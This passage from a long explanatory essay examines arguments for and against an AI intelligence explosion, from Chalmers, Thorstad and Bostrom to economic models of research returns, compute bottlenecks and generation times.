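McDermott, one of them, objected that a series of increases can reach a limit if each is exponentially smaller than the last, as in the middle column of the table. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because a system counts as the next in the sequence only if it is at least δ more intelligent than its creator. That is correct, but the definition cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next system, and Chalmers acknowledged that this is open to question. He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators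 had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the prospects for a full singularity might depend largely on it.

The economist Robin Hanson made the opposite complaint, that the conclusion was too weak to be interesting. Average IQ scores were already rising by about three points a decade, and human culture was developing too, so Hanson thought superintelligence would arrive eventually without AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, which might produce people at the level of AI+ but wouldn't open a gap like the one between a human and a mouse.

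### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) takes up the question that had disappointed Chalmers. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He doubts that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and leave machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person.

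He begins with how much growth this takes. At 2% a year, intelligence would need almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would need twenty, which Thorstad still considers too slow for an explosion. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, the kind that ends in a finite-time singularity. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. (These figures come out if a human team alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system starts by contributing as much as the team and contributes more as it improves. The thousandfold point then comes less than a day before the end.)

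Rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 implied that it would be infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. An advocate therefore has to show why growth in intelligence would continue for long enough, and Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that it would:

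- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck can slow the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits.
- Intelligence rises more slowly than the computing power behind it.

These objections don't all carry equal weight. The demand for extraordinary evidence is a standard of proof, and anyone who finds an explosion less surprising than Thorstad does will set a lower one. Bottlenecks and physical limits are real, but their importance, as with chip factories, depends on how soon they start to constrain progress.

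Thorstad's stronger claim is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and the rest take longer and longer to catch. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that AI researchers would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the ideas that remain and not from who is looking for them. But he also notes that many arguments for the singularity already include this effect. More and better AI researchers could make discoveries faster even as the remaining ones get harder, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.

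To support the last reason, Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each, the computing power applied grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. He also points out that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times as intelligent as those in 1972. He argues that anyone who claims this has to explain what kind of intelligence could have grown that much.

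Thorstad also objects to Chalmers's example of Turing. The example describes one moment very early in the history of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that gains would continue over many later rounds. It also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they did not design computers. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout, as Chalmers's version with G and H allows, doesn't solve the problem, because Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, and his achievements suggest that his own ability was far above average. Thorstad is right about this. The example does not support a claim about even two rounds, since the computer did not go on to design a successor.

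Bostrom's defence is more detailed. He treats the rate at which intelligence increases as a fraction:

rate of increase = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled design effort going into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. If optimisation power is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also halves each time intelligence doubles, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its square, which is hyperbolic growth.

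Thorstad finds Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance inadequate. Some are plausible but modest: engineers could improve the first simulated brain, train a system on the whole Library of Congress, or give it more hardware. These steps would help, but they don't imply that the gains would continue all the way to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggests that a single clever insight about software might be enough. Thorstad replies that this is possible, but that Bostrom gives no evidence for it.

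The most important disagreement is over whether recalcitrance has fallen or risen in the past. Bostrom supposes that a system doubles in capacity every eighteen months under roughly constant effort, and says that this is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with better software. That would mean recalcitrance had been falling. Thorstad replies that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law had grown many times over, and that doubling hardware does not double intelligence. On his reading, recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's equation might not give even exponential growth.

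The abstract of Thorstad's 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published abstract calls them "undersupported". The later word fits his arguments better, because he shows only that Chalmers and Bostrom did not establish that gains would last. Showing that gains would fade too soon would require measuring how quickly AI research is getting harder and how much AI contributes to that research.

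### Replies to the sceptics

Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author answered recent sceptics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue for taking the singularity hypothesis more seriously, on philosophical grounds in about half the paper and empirical grounds in the rest. They define the singularity as a period of rapid technological progress that follows once AI can contribute to AI research. Their hypothesis is considerably weaker than the one Thorstad attacks, because it does not require machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Someone could accept all of Thorstad's criticisms of Bostrom's 18-month curve and still expect rapid progress in Davidson's sense.

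*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, another response to the philosophical critics, comes close to that position. It treats the most extreme scenarios as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities by enough to matter for safety.

Part of the dispute is therefore about how large a rise in capability must be to count as an intelligence explosion. Chalmers requires a rise as large as the gap between a mouse and a human, and Thorstad's scepticism is most convincing at that scale. It is much weaker against a rise over a few rounds of improvement, since he accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

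### Is there one quantity to measure?

Both Chalmers's percentages and Thorstad's growth rates assume that intelligence can be measured as a number. In people, mental abilities tend to be correlated, and many researchers explain this with a single factor called general intelligence. Chalmers warns that the abilities of artificial systems might not be correlated this way. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devised would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be important.

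Even separating intelligence from speed is difficult. Chalmers's argument treats them as different, but after the AI researcher Marcus Hutter questioned whether there is a clear boundary, Chalmers agreed that it is hard to draw one. He imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of brilliant people did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. The being might use no better methods than they did, yet it would seem far beyond any human. Chalmers suggests distinguishing faster running from better algorithms, then choosing which of them to call intelligence. That choice affects what counts as an intelligence explosion, but not what the being could do.

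Even if everyone agrees on how to rank systems by intelligence, whether the gains between them appear to diminish depends on the scale. If four successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 on some test, each gain is tenfold. Taking the logarithm of each score gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains become 100%, 50% and 33% and appear to diminish, although the systems are the same. Chalmers wrote that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, so he restricted it to scales that fit an intuitive idea of intelligence.

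In a Princeton CITP post about the chess record, the computer scientist Ed Felten asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional only to its own logarithm, then after a time T it would have grown roughly as T × log T, barely faster than a straight line, so there would be no explosion.

Readers objected that a linear rise in Elo ratings could just as well be called an exponential rise in quality. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten accepted the mathematics and used the name "ExpElo" for an equivalent rating that would have grown exponentially. He still preferred Elo because the chess world had chosen it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide.

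Ord makes a similar point about the scale but draws a different conclusion, that it is unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" better describes computers' improvement. Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which is based on the odds of winning. Felten put the historical growth of computer ratings at about 50 points a year, which means strength on the underlying scale doubled about every 2.4 years.

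Ord has the stronger argument. Chess officials chose Elo to rank players, and it doesn't measure how much a 50-point gain would be worth to someone designing a machine. The same problem weakens Thorstad's argument from linear performance, at least for chess and Go, where he also relies on Elo. This problem doesn't help the advocates either, because they cannot show that design ability grows exponentially just by choosing a scale on which it does.

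Felten noted that chess has a best possible result from every position, so no player can be better than perfect. Citing research by Ken Regan, he put a perfect player's rating at about 3,600, when the best programs were rated about 3,400 to 3,500. Both Elo and ExpElo would therefore level off, but the average number of moves between mistakes would be infinite for a perfect program.

Ord describes the general case. Suppose an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. At first it fails once every ten tasks on average. After five years it fails once every 20 tasks, after nine years once every 100, and with a tenth of a year left, once every 1,000. After ten years it makes no mistakes, so the average number of tasks between failures is infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, even though reliability has only risen in a straight line from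 90% to 100%. Physicists call this kind of infinity a coordinate singularity because it comes from the choice of measure and disappears under a different one.

The series that never passes 120 can look explosive for the same reason. Its distance from 120 halves every round, from 20 to 10 to 5. If people measured progress by 1 divided by that distance, the score would double every round, even though the systems were approaching a ceiling.

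Ord applies the warning to the time horizon, a widely used measure from the evaluation group METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it can complete with a 50% success rate. A system with an infinite time horizon could do tasks like those in the test perfectly, however long they were. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute.

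In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten shows how exponential progress can produce a limited benefit. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer is worth nothing, and people are wrong 10% of the time, so they produce an average of 0.9 per question. An AI system whose error rate keeps halving adds nothing until it overtakes them. At 5% errors it produces 0.95, at 2.5% it produces 0.975, and it can never exceed 1. Felten allows that the benefit could be larger if doing one task better also helped with others. That exception matters a great deal to the design argument, which holds that a better AI system helps make the next one.

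Changing the scale therefore affects some claims more than others. Ord shows that a finite-time singularity remains one after taking a logarithm, though it may not on a measure with a maximum, such as reliability. But even a logarithm can make descriptions such as "exponential", "diminishing" and "10% more intelligent" false. The proportionality thesis is about percentages, so it has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

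Many recent models avoid the problem by measuring how efficiently AI systems use compute. A percentage gain in efficiency has a clear meaning, and researchers can compare it with the effort that produced it. But such models describe only what Ord calls a labour explosion.

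## Whether progress speeds up or fades: returns to research effort

Economists have an equation for weighing extra research labour against the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe a whole economy, and Ord and other recent authors apply it to AI:

dA/dt = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, *L* is research labour, and δ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.75, twice as many researchers get only 1.68 times as much done, because some of them repeat what others are doing. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate:

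growth rate of A = δ × L<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 29%. Only a growing workforce can keep the pace steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors fit this pattern. They cite *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as finding the same for AI software, where past advances do not make new ones easy enough to speed up progress without some further feedback.

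AI researchers could supply that feedback, because their number depends on *A*. If AI does all the research, labour is compute times efficiency, or C × A, and the growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = δ × C<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

With compute fixed, progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate. If β is greater, progress slows down, and if the two are equal, growth is exponential.

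The literature uses the letter *r* for two different quantities. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, use it for λ/β, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort when effort grows steadily. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of *A* in the equation for dA/dt once AI supplies the labour. Both equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates.

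The two definitions of *r* can differ in how much acceleration they indicate. Exponents of 0.75 and 0.5 give a ratio of 1.5, and so do exponents of 0.15 and 0.1. Ord's version is 1.25 for the first pair and 1.05 for the second. The difference between the exponents determines how quickly doubling times shrink, so each doubling takes 16% less time than the last with the first pair and 3% less with the second. From here on, *r* means λ/β.

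The table shows how long a series of doublings takes if the first one takes a year.

| Doublings of efficiency | Years if λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | Years if λ = β (r = 1) | Years if λ = 0.5 and β = 0.75 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 10 | 24.6 |
| 20 | 6.1 | 20 | 164 |

When *r* is 1.5, the durations of all the doublings add up to 6.3 years, so the model has a finite-time singularity. When *r* is 0.67, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before. Efficiency still has no ceiling, but the twentieth doubling alone takes about 27 years. The accelerating and fading cases are hard to tell apart at first, since only about four months separate them after two doublings.

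### Estimating the returns

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, took existing estimates of how fast software efficiency had improved, and found the exponents that best fitted both. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% credible interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so progress in those fields could quite possibly fade.

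Counting a field's papers misses relevant work done in other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a design that owes much to computer vision research. The measure of output is also crude. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement for each field, so they assumed that progress had been constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's own inputs since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, *r* is about 0.96, just below the threshold. This estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly, so including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise *r*.

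Researchers also measured all of these returns while compute was growing very quickly, and some software improvements help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that a handful of such innovations may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency. If so, part of the apparent return to research is a return to compute, and *r* would be lower with compute fixed. The same article argues that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and correcting that makes an explosion look more likely. Nobody knows which of these two opposing corrections is larger.

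### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) turns these estimates into a timetable. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less.

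Averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. On that assumption, growth would reach the tenfold rate about 17 months after AI has taken over all of the research.

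The calculation assumes that *r* stays at its estimated level and that nothing else slows progress. The result also depends on the current rate of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. Progress would reach the tenfold pace after about 29 months at the lower rate and about 14 months at the higher one.

The value of λ is also odd. It is above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work done, but the model includes λ to account for duplicated work, which should make it at most 1. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the same ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. The conclusion still holds, but "within about 1.5 years" is more precise than the evidence allows.

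Running out of possible improvements is less of a worry over this stretch. Efficiency would have grown about 370-fold by the time the pace was ten times as fast. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become a million to ten quadrillion times as efficient after full automation before reaching effective limits. That range is a judgement, but even its low end is far above 370.

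A sudden jump in the number of researchers exposes a weakness in the equation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. They assume that a day of expert research takes between 50,000 and 5 million tokens. If expert-level AI took no more compute to run than today's systems, OpenAI's compute could therefore do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ.

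With λ at 1.40, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and efficiency would double every twelve minutes. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace, which leaves out any jump at the moment of automation. Ho and Whitfill object that the model doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones designed the equation for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, so nobody has tested it under conditions like these.

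The model also counts researchers without accounting for their ability. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have little effect on the world. Chan and colleagues suggest that ignoring ability could make the estimated returns too low. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, making AI more capable could add more to research than making it cheaper.

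### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes compute. In a software-driven explosion, compute stays roughly fixed while the number of AI researchers grows, so each has less to experiment with. Whether this stops the explosion depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and run smaller ones, but they eventually have to test whether an idea works.

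Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for explosive growth in each case, with compute fixed:

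| Relation between labour and compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ is greater than β |
| In between (σ equal to 1) | λ times labour's share of research effort is greater than β |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β is negative, so ideas get easier to find |

Under the middle row's condition, even the optimistic estimates imply that progress fades. If labour's share is one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, *r* has to be above 3. Their central estimates are 1.2 to 1.9, which fall to between 0.4 and 0.63 when multiplied by that share. The bottom row's condition is stricter still, because it requires ideas to get easier to find. A fixed team of people could then produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

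They estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and they measured how far the companies had shifted from staff to compute in response. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes.

They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, which keep growing. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. Under this assumption, they estimated σ at −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

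Neither result deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in every year, which is what the second version is meant to measure. The first version assumes that total compute is all that matters. If that were true, taking the size of the largest models into account should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

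Better extrapolation from small models could remove the bottleneck, whereas more efficient algorithms do not remove it by themselves, because they make the frontier models more efficient along with the experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth the size, the same compute can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models in some cases, and that AI might get better at it. Extrapolation would have to keep improving to change the conditions in the table, since a fixed advantage would only speed up research.

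Complementary inputs also allow a large temporary speedup. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula to calculate that, if σ is about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent labour would make software progress about 30 times as fast with no extra compute. If labour and compute start with equal weight, lowering σ to 0.5 cuts the maximum speedup to a factor of two, and lowering it to zero eliminates the speedup.

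So the bottom row of the table rules out growth without limit, but a value of σ just below 1 would still permit an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense. The strength of the bottleneck matters more than its existence, and the available data are not enough to measure that strength. To measure it, Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they discover.

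### Data and feedback

Training also needs data, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems better than they are. Developers have partly overcome this in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from those a computer confirms as correct.

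AI research suits this method fairly well. An AI agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result improved. In biology, a test may take weeks and give an unclear result. A shortage of data might therefore barely slow the feedback loop but greatly limit what it produces.

Cunningham and colleagues include this possibility in their model by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. If only the narrow capabilities feed back, algorithms could improve faster and faster while progress in messier work stays slow. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover something that helps everywhere, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

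The source of past gains is also disputed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering pre-training text looks like a one-time improvement, but making new tasks for post-training could yield gains for longer, and AI could do much of that work. If Millidge is right, forecasters who extrapolate from new algorithms are wrong about what drove most of the past progress.

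### Tasks that resist automation

Tasks that only people can do limit how much AI can speed up research, much as sequential steps limit the speedup from running chips in parallel. If people still do a necessary tenth of the work at their usual speed, research can go at most ten times as fast. Getting to twenty times requires automating at least half of that tenth. Continued acceleration therefore depends on AI taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough, and the last ones may be the hardest to automate.

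Chan and colleagues respond with a theoretical result from a 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists, in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research can in principle produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Tasks that resist automation are therefore not a decisive objection, but whether automation will be fast enough remains open. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will matter.

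Uneven automation could also produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress looks explosive for a while and then stalls. If training a model involves two procedures that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that procedure's compute would only halve the total. Progress would then stall unless AI learned to improve the other procedure. Some improvements also have little room to grow. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its speed.

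Long training runs are another friction on Chan and colleagues' list, and they limit how often a better system can join the research.

### Ordinary acceleration and self-amplification

AI can make research faster without setting off a process that keeps accelerating. A tool that permanently doubled every researcher's output would double the pace once, and ideas would go on getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as a state in which AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities:

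- the returns to research effort, *r*;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms become more efficient.

Acceleration sustains itself if *r*, the returns to research effort, multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% gain in efficiency, is greater than 1. The analysis sets *r* to 1 because efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and finds that a 1% gain in efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points. Each additional point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% to reach the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

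The actual figure was probably lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. Over 16 points, that is a gain of 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, and research output should rise by less than engineers' productivity because research also needs compute. They conclude that the loop was not self-sustaining over this period. But 9% is an average, and they expect the latest points to raise productivity more than the early ones did.

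The comparison also depends heavily on *r*. The threshold drops from 15% to about 13% if *r* is 1.2, and to about 8% if *r* is 1.9, the highest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates. At 1.9, the engineers' figure would be just above the threshold, so the uncertainty about returns is large enough to change whether the systems of 2026 pass it.

This test leaves out money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to improve the next system. This loop makes acceleration easier to sustain, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic effects to be slower.

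In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar threshold by a different route. The model uses a reproduction number, much like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and deployment. σ measures how much harder the gain makes further progress, and does not refer to substitution in this formula. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effects die away if R is below 1. In Jones's equation, R is λ/β when research is fully automated and none of the benefit is lost.

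Suppose an improvement can make later research 3% more productive but makes further progress 2.5% harder. If a third of the benefit is lost because people cannot review AI-written code fast enough, R is 0.8. Fixing the review process raises R to 1.2, and the system becomes self-amplifying without any change in the model. Burtsev therefore argues that the transition need not come at any particular level of intelligence.

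In the basic model, more spending on compute or staff does not change R, because it speeds up both the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas. Fast progress is therefore poor evidence of self-amplification, and slow progress is poor evidence against it because a process with R only slightly above 1 builds up gradually. When R is 1.2, the extra gain from an improvement takes nearly four development cycles to double, even with research running as fast as possible.

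Self-amplification can also end. In Burtsev's reference case, there is an effective limit to what one research approach can achieve, and progress gets harder as AI nears it. If R starts at 2 and the feedback stays equally strong, R falls to 1 halfway to the limit. Capability continues to rise after that, but its gains no longer multiply. A new approach could raise the limit and restart self-amplification.

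The feedback may also extend beyond one company. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither laboratory is self-amplifying alone, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. A company that measured only its own feedback would conclude that its gains were fading, even though the industry was accelerating.

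## How long one generation takes

Jones's equation assumes that an improvement in AI software speeds up research as soon as it exists. In practice, a developer finds a better method, trains a system with it, and tests the system before using it to work on the next improvement. Ord compares this cycle to the howl that builds up when a microphone picks up its own speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth curve describes such short steps well enough, but it can be badly wrong for AI research, where one step can last months or years.

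Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the loop once. He borrows it from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. It differs from the doubling time, which also depends on how much ability grows in each round. A loop that doubles ability in one second has the same doubling time as a loop that quadruples it in two seconds, but half the generation time.

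Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a yearly rate equal to its own square. If growth is continuous, ability reaches infinity after one year. If growth comes in yearly generations, each adding the square of the current level, ability goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. The doubling time shrinks from a year in the first generation to less than five weeks in the fifth, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. But ability is finite after every generation, and only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date, so a fixed generation time makes a finite-time singularity impossible, however large each gain is. The same is true if the generation time shrinks but never falls below some minimum, as when making a chip always takes at least six months.

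Rounds also change what Jones's equation predicts. The table compares the earlier accelerating case (λ = 0.75, β = 0.5) with one in which better systems take over the research only once every six months.

| Years | Efficiency if improvements take effect at once | Efficiency of the AI doing the research if it changes every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 57 | 24 |
| 6 | about 236,000 | about 490 |
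| 6.3 | infinite | about 490 |
| 8 | – | about 330,000 |
| 9 | – | nearly 700 million |

The singularity disappears, but the explosion does not. A millionfold gain takes about eight and a half years instead of six.

### Fitting infinitely many rounds into a finite time

Ord works out exactly how fast the rounds would have to shorten to bring the singularity back. Let T<sub>n</sub> be the length of the *n*th round and ΔA<sub>n</sub> the gain in ability from it. His theorem is:

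A(t) has a finite-time singularity if and only if Σ T<sub>n</sub> is finite and Σ ΔA<sub>n</sub> = ∞

Infinitely many generations happen by a fixed date and carry ability past every finite level if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity. Without a finite total time, only finitely many generations fit in before any date, and if the gains have a finite total, ability never rises by more than that total.

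If rounds take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year, and so on, infinitely many fit into one year, so there is a singularity at the end of that year even if each round raises ability by only one point. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their total length has no limit. The first 83 take five years, and the first 12,400 or so take ten. By then a round lasts about 43 minutes, but this series never produces a singularity, even if each round brings an enormous gain.

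Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other, as Ord illustrates with two extreme loops. In the first, the rounds last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each multiplies ability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. In the second, the *n*th round is barely shorter, at 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup>, and adds only 1/*n* to ability. Only the second loop has a singularity, despite its much smaller gains. Suppose both start with an ability of 1 and a first round of one year. After 25 months, ability is a 620-digit number in the first loop and about 3 in the second, which needs a century to reach infinity. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how much ability would grow in the first few years.

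The roboticist Hans Moravec had found the same threshold earlier, using continuous equations, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He assumed that knowledge grows at a rate set by the speed of computers. If that speed is proportional to knowledge, growth is only exponential, but if it is proportional to the square of knowledge, there is a singularity. He could not solve the cases in between and guessed that growth there might be too fast to compute.

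Four years later, Moravec (2003) showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the growth was much slower. The equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. This growth is still extremely fast, but x is finite at every date. Squaring the factor in brackets brings back the singularity.

Ord expresses the threshold in generations of machines. If every generation takes the same amount of research, the total time is finite only if the *n*th generation's speed, relative to the first, grows faster than n × log n × log log n × ..., with the logarithms continuing. If speed rises in proportion to *n*, the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If it rises with the square of *n*, they take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64. Speed has to keep rising without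 limit, but it doesn't have to double each time, as it did in Yudkowsky's halving series.

The rounds need not be regular either. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models ideas that arrive one at a time, at random, with shorter average waits as AI improves. In each simulated history, capability rises in steps but still reaches infinity at a finite date, because the average waits shrink geometrically. Stepwise progress can therefore still lead to a singularity, unless there is a minimum wait between steps. The paper also finds that even for someone who knew every parameter, uncertainty about the remaining time would stay the same proportion of that time as the explosion approached.

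### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. In models where the rate of improvement is proportional to a power of *A*, as in Jones's equation with AI labour, all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity. Moravec's double exponential is super-exponential without reaching a singularity, but only a very narrow range of continuous equations behave this way. According to Ord, Ray Kurzweil thought this kind of growth more plausible than a true singularity. Ord first treats it as little more than a curiosity, but it becomes the normal form of super-exponential growth once he accounts for each round of improvement taking some minimum time.

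His example is a measure of intelligence that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A reader of the economic models might take this for the start of a singularity. If the monthly rate simply goes on rising by ten percentage points, though, there isn't one. Ability rises about 310-fold in the first year and about 80-million-fold over two years, and it is finite on every date after that. (Ord gives the formula e<sup>0.05t²</sup>, with *t* in months, which assumes continuous compounding and so rises faster.)

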